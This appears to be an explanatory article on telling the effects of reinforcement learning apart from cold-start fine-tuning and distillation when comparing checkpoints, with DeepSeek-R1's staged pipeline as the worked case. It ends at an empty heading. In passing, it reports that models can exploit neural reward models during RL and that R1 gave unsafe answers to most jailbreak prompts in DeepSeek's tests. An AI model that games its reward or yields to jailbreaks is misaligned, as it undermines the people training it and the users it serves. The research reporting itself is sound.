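# Separating the effects of reinforcement learning from cold-start fine-tuning and distillation when comparing model checkpoints

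## Training stages, and what a difference between two checkpoints can show

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models in stages and can save the model's weights after each one. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training. One of the later stages is usually reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The base model is the checkpoint from before any of these later stages.

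The training that turns a base model into a finished reasoning model usually includes both RL and fine-tuning on worked examples, which in many cases another model wrote. When it does, comparing the two models measures the effect of the whole pipeline, but researchers often credit RL with everything that changed.

This matters in AI alignment because researchers disagree over whether RL rewrites a model's dispositions (such as its tendency to refuse a request or double-check its work) or mostly selects among dispositions the base model already had. If RL mostly selects, careful study of the base model should reveal much of what the finished model will do. If RL rewrites, the reward deserves most of the scrutiny. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from a comparison that mixes RL with imitation of another model's text.

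Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, describe a split between work that treats RL as a refiner of existing skills and work that reports large gains beyond them. They attribute much of the disagreement to uncontrolled training pipelines, because researchers outside the developer who don't know what the pretraining text contained can't list the skills the model had before RL began.

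### The stages

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. It adjusts the model's weights over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that each token becomes more probable given the ones before it. The resulting model is good at continuing text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that it is not yet good at following instructions, since the training objective did not include that.

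Mid-training is a late part of pretraining on selected data, often mathematics, code and reasoning traces (written-out chains of steps). The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the first and more than the second. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post on training methods by the company Thinking Machines Lab, also uses the term for a step most people would call distillation, in which a base model imitates a reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts. So when a release is labelled "base model", a reader should still check what the model was trained on.

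All later stages are post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with example responses, raising the probability of every token in those responses. Cold-start fine-tuning is SFT on a set of long reasoning examples to prepare the model for RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models from Alibaba, says it is preferable to keep this stage small, so that it instils basic reasoning patterns and leaves room for RL to improve on them.

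Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually, the teacher generates its solutions once, and SFT trains the student on these fixed traces. Thinking Machines Lab explains the drawback: the student trains only on situations the teacher reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher didn't, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover.

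On-policy distillation is meant to fix this by training the student on text that its own current version generates. The teacher scores each token in the student's answer by the probability it assigns to that token, given the text so far. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence, which is the average, over the student's tokens, of the student's log-probability minus the teacher's. The post compares this to having a chess coach grade each of your moves, and ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families that now use the method, so quite a few finished models have gone through it at some stage of training.

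RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains the model on its own text, but a rule or a program checks the answer and gives one reward for the whole response. In the chess comparison, this is playing without a coach and learning only whether you won. An older form, RL from human feedback, takes its reward from a model of human preferences. A single pipeline can contain both kinds, so "the RL stage" may refer to two stages. For example, Qwen3's largest models go through a "reasoning RL" stage with checkable answers and later a "general RL" stage, which covers more than 20 tasks and takes some of its rewards from other models' judgements.

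Wang and colleagues show that one formula covers most of these methods. An update is a sum over tokens, where each token contributes the direction in weight space that would make it more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In pretraining and SFT the coefficient is always 1. In RL it depends on the reward and can be negative, so training can also make some of the model's own text less probable. Rejection sampling is between SFT and RL. Developers have a model answer many times, keep the correct answers and run SFT on those, so the coefficient is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A developer can accurately call this SFT, even though it selects by correctness much as RLVR does.

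### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the Chinese company DeepSeek describes the algorithm behind its reasoning models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Qwen3's reasoning RL uses it too. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and each response i gets a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

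The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in that one group. Say a model answers a question four times and only one answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training makes every token of the right response more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If three of the four answers were right, each right one would get only about +0.58, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rare. A clip and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limit the size of the training steps.

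If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from reward on that question. Implementations have to guard against dividing by zero in this case.

One way an earlier stage can change what RL can do is by raising the model's initial chance of success. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard question, all 16 attempts will fail about 85% of the time. If SFT first raises that chance to 10%, all 16 fail only about 19% of the time, so RL gets a usable signal from the question far more often. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) treats a non-trivial initial chance of success as a condition for this kind of RL to work at all. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical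 model of training, where SFT improves accuracy from the first step, while RL barely improves it at first and then improves it quickly.

### The arithmetic of attribution

Let B be the base model's score on some measure, S the score after SFT, R the score after RL alone, started directly from the base, and SR the score after SFT and then RL. There are now two RL effects:

- from the base, R − B
- after SFT, SR − S

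The interaction is the difference between them, (SR − S) − (R − B). If it is zero, RL adds the same amount from either starting point and it makes sense to speak of "the effect of RL". If not, it doesn't. Here are two invented models, with invented scores in percent of problems solved:

| | Invented model where the stages overlap | Invented model where RL needs SFT |
|---|---|---|
| B, base | 20 | 5 |
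| S, after SFT | 50 | 30 |
| R, after RL alone | 45 | 6 |
| SR, after SFT and RL | 60 | 50 |
| RL effect from the base, R − B | 25 | 1 |
| RL effect after SFT, SR − S | 10 | 20 |
| Interaction | −15 | +19 |
| Total change, SR − B | 40 | 45 |

The differences between successive checkpoints always sum to the total change, since (S − B) + (SR − S) = SR − B, but the share attributed to RL can depend on the order of the stages. In the model with overlapping stages, SFT adds 30 points and RL then adds 10, so RL accounts for a quarter of the 40-point gain. RL run directly from the base adds 25 points. If SFT after RL also ended at 60, it would add the other 15, and RL would account for five eighths of the same gain. (The final score could differ, because training stages don't generally give the same model in either order.) Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does,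 would give RL 17.5 points, but that is a bookkeeping rule, and RL didn't change the score by 17.5 points in either run.

For the invented model where RL needs SFT, someone who correctly measured only B and R would conclude that RL has almost no effect, while someone who correctly measured only S and SR would conclude that it adds 20 points.

An interaction between SFT and RL can come partly from the choice of scale. If each stage cuts a model's failure rate to a quarter, whatever its starting value, a base model that fails on 80% of problems will fail on 20% after either stage alone and on 5% after both. RL then lowers the failure rate by 60 percentage points from the base but by only 15 after SFT, which is a large negative interaction, even though RL divides the failure rate by four in both cases. Benchmarks with a ceiling at 100% easily produce this pattern, so a smaller RL effect near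 the top of the scale is weak evidence that SFT had already taught what RL teaches.

The choice of measure matters even more. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Zhang and colleagues trained small models (100 million parameters) on synthetic arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. On the kinds of problems it covered, RL clearly raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128, so comparing the same two checkpoints shows a large RL effect on one measure and none on the other. On harder problems, RL did raise pass@128, provided that its training questions were just beyond what the model could already do reliably.

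Experiments have found both positive and negative interactions between SFT and RL. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), RL from the base model hardly converged because the model followed the task so badly that almost all its outputs scored low. *PriFT* (2026) applied one RL recipe to several SFT checkpoints and found that a stronger checkpoint gained less from RL than a plain SFT checkpoint did. SFT can also affect the kind of change RL makes. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which RL after SFT mostly sharpened the model's existing output distribution, while direct RL could also improve pass@k at higher k. Similar interactions occur in distillation. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a short SFT warm-up before on-policy distillation added 6.1 points with an ordinary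 teacher and 1.6 points with a teacher that RL had improved.

Most published pipelines supply at best S and SR. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a cybersecurity model, compares the SFT checkpoint with the final one to isolate the effect of RL. Qwen3's developers report that their largest model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps of reasoning RL. This 15-point gain is the effect of RL on a cold-started checkpoint. It is a much better estimate of RL's effect than a comparison with the base model would give, but it doesn't show what RL would have done from the base, because the pipeline has no such branch.

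### Lineage through weights and lineage through data

A checkpoint has a weight lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which training continued, and a data lineage, the set of models whose outputs it learned from. The two lineages can have no models in common, and RL can be part of one but not the other.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made by SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on roughly 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, with no RL. Its starting weights came from a mathematics model that never went through R1's training, but its fine-tuning data came from R1, which had two stages of RL. The student could therefore pick up habits that RL gave R1 by copying R1's outputs, without any RL of its own. If such a model double-checks its answers, this doesn't show that SFT alone would produce the habit, or that RL acted on the student.

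People sometimes mistake distillation for RL. Thinking Machines Lab describes Qwen3-8B as having learned instruction following and reasoning "with RL", and suggests that RL changes only small parts of a network and may therefore be fragile under further training. But according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 8B model is one of six smaller models that were distilled from RL-trained teachers instead of going through the four-stage process. The distillation used fixed teacher outputs first and was then on-policy.

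For the larger Qwen3 models, one pipeline combines the two lineages. The cold-start examples came from an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and the developers discarded responses with wrong final answers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) classes QwQ-32B as a mixed model, made by SFT followed by RL. So the step from B to S used text from a model already trained with RL, even though that step involved no RL run of its own. Comparing S with SR still measures what the new RL run did to these weights, but it can't show where a behaviour first came from.

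Cetin and colleagues describe the practice of running RL, collecting reasoning traces from the resulting model, and using them to cold-start the original checkpoint again before another round of RL. After that cold start, the model has been fine-tuned on the outputs of an RL-trained model but has not itself been trained with RL.

A base model may also have been trained on other models' outputs. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, yet *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had been exposed to a good deal of reasoning-trace data. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data. That may well be true, but the base model was still trained on those answers, and anyone who pretrains on a recent web crawl probably has the same problem.

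### Rival explanations for a difference

When a model changes between two checkpoints and RL seems the obvious cause, six other explanations need checking.

- Another stage may have done it. Qwen's developers started from one distilled 8B checkpoint at 55.0% on AIME 2024 and tried two ways forward. In the figures that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, RL brought it to 67.6% and on-policy distillation to 74.4%, with about a tenth of the GPU hours. A reader who saw only the base and the 74.4% model could easily credit RL on that model with the whole gain.
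- The ability may come from reasoning data in pretraining or mid-training. Zhang and colleagues kept the RL recipe fixed and varied how often pretraining showed the model simple problems in an unfamiliar setting. With none, or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to carry skills over to that setting. With 1% it succeeded, even on the hardest problems. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier work on full language models in which a small dose of reasoning data before SFT and RL brought large gains, though much of that work used small datasets and narrow tasks.
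- The prompt may have held the base model back. DeepSeek's RL used a template that asks for reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags, and it rewarded the format with the same weight as correctness. A base model that gets a bare question may ramble on, or put a correct answer where the grader doesn't look. Some of the measured gain is then a gain in gradable answers.
- More training of any kind might have had the same result. Thinking Machines Lab extrapolates that ordinary distillation on about 2 million prompts, instead of 400,000, would lift its student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024, at a cost similar to that of Qwen's RL run. Nobody ran that experiment for the post, and the trend could stall. Still, the fair control for an RL stage is an equal helping of the previous stage, and few comparisons have one.
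- Numerical precision can create or hide differences. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A small change can disappear in the rounding, and a comparison of the saved files will then count a weight as untouched although training moved it.
- Finally there is chance. One AIME has 30 problems across its two papers, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Qwen's developers average over 64 attempts at each problem, which steadies the score of one checkpoint, but a second run of the same recipe with another random seed would produce a different checkpoint, with a score of its own.

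## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero by running RL directly on the base model, without fine-tuning it first. It trained R1 by alternating SFT and RL over four stages, and later published benchmark scores for the checkpoint after each stage. Very few developers have reported the effect of RL both on a base model and on the same model after SFT.

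DeepSeek's account has two main versions, a preprint from January 2025 and a peer-reviewed paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the *Nature* paper as an update of the preprint. The versions differ on some points that matter for attribution.

### R1-Zero: RL directly on the base

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active per token. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and two rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward compares a mathematical answer with a reference answer, or runs a program against test cases. The format reward checks that the reasoning is inside its tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it found that models may learn to exploit them in long RL runs. It also left advice such as "check your work" out of the prompt template to see which strategies appeared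 unprompted.

Over 10,400 training steps, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so RL's effect from this base (R − B) is 62.3 points. The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. A response that is cut off before its final answer earns no accuracy reward, so the old limit probably penalised some long attempts that would have reached a correct answer. The 62.3-point rise is the effect of RL with this length schedule, and a run held at the shorter limit would probably have ended lower.

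The end point is also uncertain. In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero scores 71.0% on AIME 2024, which would make the RL effect 55.4 points. This score may belong to a checkpoint from before the length change, but R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are identical in both versions, which would be odd for different checkpoints. Anyone who downloads R1-Zero to study it should measure its score rather than assume 77.9%.

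A smaller problem is that DeepSeek measured the starting figure of 15.6% differently from the finished models' scores. It took the starting figure from the beginning of the training run, with 16 responses per question, but averaged the finished models' scores over 64. Its table comparing V3-Base with the finished models leaves the base's AIME entry blank. The difference in measurement can't account for much of a 62-point gain.

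RL on the base model also changed scores on tasks it did not directly reward. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions such as a limit on the number of sentences, the score fell from 58.6 for V3-Base to 46.6 for R1-Zero. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it rose from 20.1 to 30.3. R1-Zero probably reasons its way to facts the model already had, or answers in a form that is easier to grade. Either is more likely than RL on mathematics and code having taught it new facts.

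DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, among them "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold over the course of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages of training. That may be right, but the spikes begin close to when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The counts are also totals, and responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so the counts would rise even if the model used these words at a constant rate. Researchers outside DeepSeek have since found reflective passages in V3-Base's own answers, before any RL. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's peer reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that conclusions about what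 goes on inside the models are premature.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning is hard to read and mixes languages, mostly Chinese and English. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this and to make the model useful beyond problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek calls the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. Cold-start SFT on thousands of long reasoning examples produced Dev1.
2. A first RL stage, on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, produced Dev2. Besides accuracy and format, DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language.
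3. SFT on 804,745 samples produced Dev3. About 600,000 were reasoning samples, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.
4. A second RL stage of 1,700 steps produced R1. It covered all kinds of prompts and added neural reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table gives the scores on five benchmarks, with R1-Zero for comparison. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, another language model judges the quality of open-ended answers.

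| | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold-start SFT) | Dev2 (first RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (second RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first RL stage mainly affected reasoning scores. AIME rose by 15.0 points and GPQA by 4.6, while IF-Eval hardly changed and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. The second RL stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but only 1.7 on AIME and 0.3 on GPQA. The step to Dev3 brought moderate gains on IF-Eval and AlpacaEval, and a large gain on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, from 25.6 to 44.8. DeepSeek attributes the Aider-Polyglot gain to the code engineering data in the SFT set.

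These differences reflect the rewards used in training. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on ranked responses, so the second RL stage optimised something close to what AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure. But in one of DeepSeek's experiments, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek says it ran RL for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward signal.

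The roles of the two RL stages overlap somewhat, though. DeepSeek calls the last stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, but R1's Codeforces rating is 283 points above Dev3's, a larger gain than the 153 points added by the first RL stage.

The IF-Eval results illustrate why a claim about the effect of RL should specify the starting checkpoint and the reward. RL on the base model lowered the score by 12.0 points, RL after the cold start barely changed it, and RL with preference rewards raised it by 5.2 points. All three runs used GRPO and started from the same base model or a checkpoint derived from it.

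### How much of the AIME gain RL gets credit for

R1 scores 64.2 points higher than V3-Base on AIME. When the stages are counted in the order DeepSeek lists them, the two SFT stages add 43.4 and 4.1 points (47.5 in total), and the two RL stages add 15.0 and 1.7 (16.7 in total). By this count, RL accounts for about a quarter of the gain. But R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base with RL alone, scores 62.3 points above it, or 97% of the full R1 pipeline's gain.

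The two results are compatible, because the SFT stages trained on text that RL had helped to produce. To make the cold-start set, DeepSeek sampled several solutions per problem from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. It then had DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, clean up the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model imitated their rewrites on further traces, and people checked the results. (The January version lists other sources as well, such as prompting models directly for detailed answers with reflection.)

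For the later SFT stage, DeepSeek sampled the reasoning responses from the final checkpoint of the first RL stage, again keeping only correct ones. According to the published statistics, samples on mathematics, code, science and logic make up about 94% of the tokens in the set. SFT trains token by token, so the great majority of the training signal at this stage came from reasoning text, most of it written by a model already trained with RL.

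Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, creating the SFT data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. More than two thirds of the total compute therefore went into R1-Zero, which contributed only text to R1 and none of its weights.

The rewriting makes it harder to tell where R1's habits came from. DeepSeek preferred cold-start traces that begin by understanding the problem and then include reflection and verification, and it had them written in the first person because users like that. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering choices. If R1 stops to check a step, the habit could come from RL on R1-Zero, the selection of traces, DeepSeek-V3's edits or an annotator, and we can't tell which from the benchmark scores.

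RL added 62.3 points from the base but only 15.0 after the cold start, so the interaction between SFT and RL is −47.3 points. The ceiling at 100% explains some of that, but probably not all, because RL on the base also divided the failure rate by 3.8 (from 84.4% to 22.1%), whereas RL on Dev1 divided it by only 1.6 (from 41.0% to 26.0%). The simplest explanation is that the cold start had already produced much of the improvement that RL would have found. However, the two RL runs also differed in compute and reward. R1-Zero's run alone used well over twice the compute of all of R1's training, and the run on Dev1 had the extra language reward.

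DeepSeek goes further, concluding that SFT may impede a model's ability to explore because human-written answers often leave out reflection and verification. R1-Zero does beat R1 on GPQA and on a Chinese national mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8). But the SFT data in R1's pipeline were mostly model-written and full of reflection, so the comparison doesn't test that explanation. A fair test would run the same RL recipe for the same number of steps from V3-Base and from Dev1.

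DeepSeek also describes Dev1's lower AIME score, 18.9 points below R1-Zero's, as a partial degradation in reasoning. That wording is misleading because Dev1 was trained from a fresh copy of the base model, not from R1-Zero. Training on a few thousand examples raised its AIME score by 43.4 points. So few examples can't have taught it much new mathematics, which is some evidence that the base model was already close to solving many of these problems.

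### Which weights R1 descends from

DeepSeek produced Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base, not Dev2, according to its own documents. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* says that the company used the new data to retrain V3-Base. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), names V3-Base as the model fine-tuned in both SFT stages and gives one set of hyperparameters for both. Wang and colleagues' survey instead describes a single chain of training, as the stage numbering suggests, in which the second SFT stage starts from the checkpoint that the first RL stage produced.

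If that is right, Dev1 and Dev2 are not ancestors of R1 in the weight lineage. R1's weights went from V3-Base through one SFT stage to Dev3, and then through 1,700 steps of RL. The first RL stage influenced R1 only through the samples it supplied. The accounting changes a great deal:

| Way of counting the AIME gain | Credited to SFT | Credited to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Stages in the order listed, V3-Base to Dev1 to Dev2 to Dev3 to R1 | 47.5 | 16.7 |
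| R1's weight lineage, V3-Base to Dev3 to R1 | 62.5 | 1.7 |
| R1-Zero, V3-Base with RL alone | 0 | 62.3 |

In the weight lineage, SFT on the 800,000 samples raises the AIME score almost exactly as much as RL did for R1-Zero. The 4.1-point gap between Dev2 and Dev3 is therefore the difference between Dev2 and a model trained on its filtered outputs, not the effect of any training stage. DeepSeek reports one run of each stage, and on a 30-problem contest 4.1 points is a little over one problem and 1.7 points is half a problem, so neither difference is much evidence.

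### What the released checkpoints can show

The Dev checkpoints would be the most useful for isolating the effect of RL, but DeepSeek's list of released weights includes only R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models. The revised paper also announces a release of the SFT and RL data, which someone could use to try to rebuild Dev3, but it gives the placeholder "xxx" instead of an address. Outsiders can therefore compare the published scores on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but they can't run new tests on Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3, such as measuring how often each refuses a request.

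Three pairs remain, counting V3-Base, whose weights are also public.

- V3-Base and R1-Zero differ by one RL run and nothing else. This is the pair to use for the effect of RL from the base. Its limits are that there is only one run, with a length change in the middle, and that it tells us nothing about RL after SFT.
- V3-Base and R1 differ by the whole pipeline. A change in weights between them combines SFT on 800,000 samples with 1,700 steps of RL, and a change in behaviour may also come from R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3 or the annotators, by way of the data.
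- R1-Zero and R1 are siblings, and neither was trained from the other's weights. The difference between them is not the effect of any stage. The pair is still useful for tracing habits. If both models have a habit that V3-Base lacks, RL on this base can produce it, and R1 may have inherited it through the data. If only R1 has it, the rewriting, the other SFT data and the preference rewards are all candidates.

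Comparing R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning RL on safety. Both models went through SFT and RL, but on different data and with different rewards, and R1's last RL stage included harmlessness training. DeepSeek tested both models without its external filter, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of them and V3 to 36.4%. On the same questions without the jailbreaks, the figures were 25.2% and 17.6%. Reasoning RL may have weakened R1's tendency to refuse, but DeepSeek's stage-by-stage table has no safety benchmark, so the stage responsible is unknown.

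### The distilled models, and distillation against RL

DeepSeek made the six R1-Distill models by SFT alone, training for two to three epochs on the same 800,000 samples it used for Dev3. It left out RL to show what distillation could do, and said that adding RL could improve the models substantially. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen versions started from Qwen2.5-Math models, the 14B and 32B versions from general Qwen2.5 models, and the 8B Llama version from Llama-3.1-8B. The 70B version started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so comparing it with a Llama base model would combine the effects of Meta's post-training and DeepSeek's distillation.

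DeepSeek describes the samples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but according to its detailed recipe, the reasoning samples came from the checkpoint after the first RL stage, before R1 was finished. The teacher for reasoning was therefore Dev2, and R1's second RL stage did not influence the distilled models' training data. These models are closer to smaller versions of Dev3 than to copies of R1. The preference rewards of the last RL stage can't have contributed to any RL-derived features found inside the distilled models.

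To compare distillation with RL directly, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, sampling 512 responses per step, or over five million in total. It then compared the resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the distilled model that also started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (RL) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distillation) |
|---|---|---|
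| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model outscores the small model trained with RL on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME. This is a convincing reason to distill when a strong teacher is available and the budget is limited. But it is weak evidence about RL and SFT as methods, because the distilled model learned from the filtered solutions of a 671-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with RL. The experiment also lacks a run of RL on top of the distilled checkpoint, so we can't tell whether the gains from distillation and RL would overlap or add up.

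In a smaller experiment that held more fixed, DeepSeek ran RL on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without a reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower. Both runs began at the same checkpoint, so the differences can reasonably be attributed to the reward, though single runs can also differ by chance.

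### What V3-Base had already seen

V3-Base's web data already included reasoning traces and answers from OpenAI's models, so even comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero doesn't show what RL can do for a model that has never been trained on worked-out reasoning. DeepSeek believes this exposure to reasoning enables the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, which RL can then identify and improve. This is close to the claim that RL selects among abilities the base model already has, even though DeepSeek's model is the one people most often cite for the opposite view.

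Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company 0 for its account of how it acquires data. The report also quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets from third parties. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that V3-Base's data came "exclusively" from web pages and e-books, unless the remark about third parties concerns other models.

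Test problems may also have contaminated the training data. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared any run of ten words or word pieces with an evaluation question or solution, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases. The base model's data extend to July 2024, some months after AIME 2024. But R1 also scored 75% on AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so memorised answers can't explain most of its performance.

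DeepSeek tried to rule out the influence of other reasoning models by running about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released this base model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version. RL therefore doesn't need leaked reasoning traces from o1 to work. DeepSeek's claim that the base model had seen no reasoning trajectories is too strong, since people and earlier chatbots had been writing step-by-step solutions for years. The comparison with the Instruct model also doesn't show how much RL improved the base model, because that requires the base model's own score.

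The gain on this 7B model was far smaller than on V3-Base. DeepSeek reports that its first attempts at RL on small models, a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their responses grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves and didn't make good use of the extra length. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It attributes the difference to model capacity, but the larger models also had different pretraining data, and the experiments don't separate the two.

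## How much repeated runs of one recipe differ

DeepSeek's Dev3 checkpoint scored 4.1 points higher than Dev2 on AIME 2024, but that gap comes from a single run of each stage. If DeepSeek repeated the stages with new random seeds, the gap might grow, disappear or reverse, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

The same doubt applies to any RL effect measured in a single run. Settling it requires measuring the noise floor, which is how much runs of the same recipe differ when only the random seed changes.

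### Where the chance comes in

A benchmark score depends on chance in three ways.

- The test contains some problems and not others.
- Models usually sample their responses at random, so one checkpoint can score differently on the same test twice.
- The training run has its own luck. The seed determines the order of the data and the initial values of any newly added weights. In RL it also determines which responses the model samples during training. Those responses are the training data, so a lucky answer early on can change what the model learns from later.

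A hard set of problems lowers the scores of both checkpoints tested on it, so much of the effect cancels out when the scores are compared. The choice of problems still matters when generalising from AIME 2024 to mathematics as a whole, because one checkpoint may happen to suit those 30 problems. The formulas below treat the test as fixed.

Let σ_train be the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, and σ_eval the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one checkpoint. Suppose researchers train each of two equally noisy recipes once and average k evaluations of each checkpoint. The variance of the difference between the two scores is

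2(σ²_train + σ²_eval/k)

The factor of 2 is there because each checkpoint has its own luck. Here is what happens with invented values of 2 points for σ_train and 6 points for σ_eval:

| Evaluations per checkpoint (k) | Standard deviation of the difference, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 3.0 |
| unlimited | 2.8 |

The first 16 evaluations of a checkpoint help a lot, but further ones hardly help because they can't remove the variation between training runs, σ_train. Even with 64 evaluations of each checkpoint, a difference has to exceed about 5.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. More training runs help because averaging over n runs per recipe divides the whole variance by n. Splitting the same 64 evaluations per recipe equally across four runs reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 3.0 to 1.8 points.

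An RL effect measured from a given checkpoint has less noise, because only the RL run varies. Its variance is σ²_RL + 2σ²_eval/k, where σ_RL is the standard deviation between RL runs from that checkpoint.

If DeepSeek averaged over 64 responses per problem for Dev2 and Dev3, as it did for its finished models, random variation in the sampled responses probably doesn't explain the gap between their scores. At a success rate of about 76% on 30 problems, that variation has a standard deviation of at most 1.0 point for each score and 1.4 points for the difference. Random variation in training could still explain the gap, but outsiders can only estimate the size of that variation from other people's repeated runs.

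### A fine-tuning recipe trained three times

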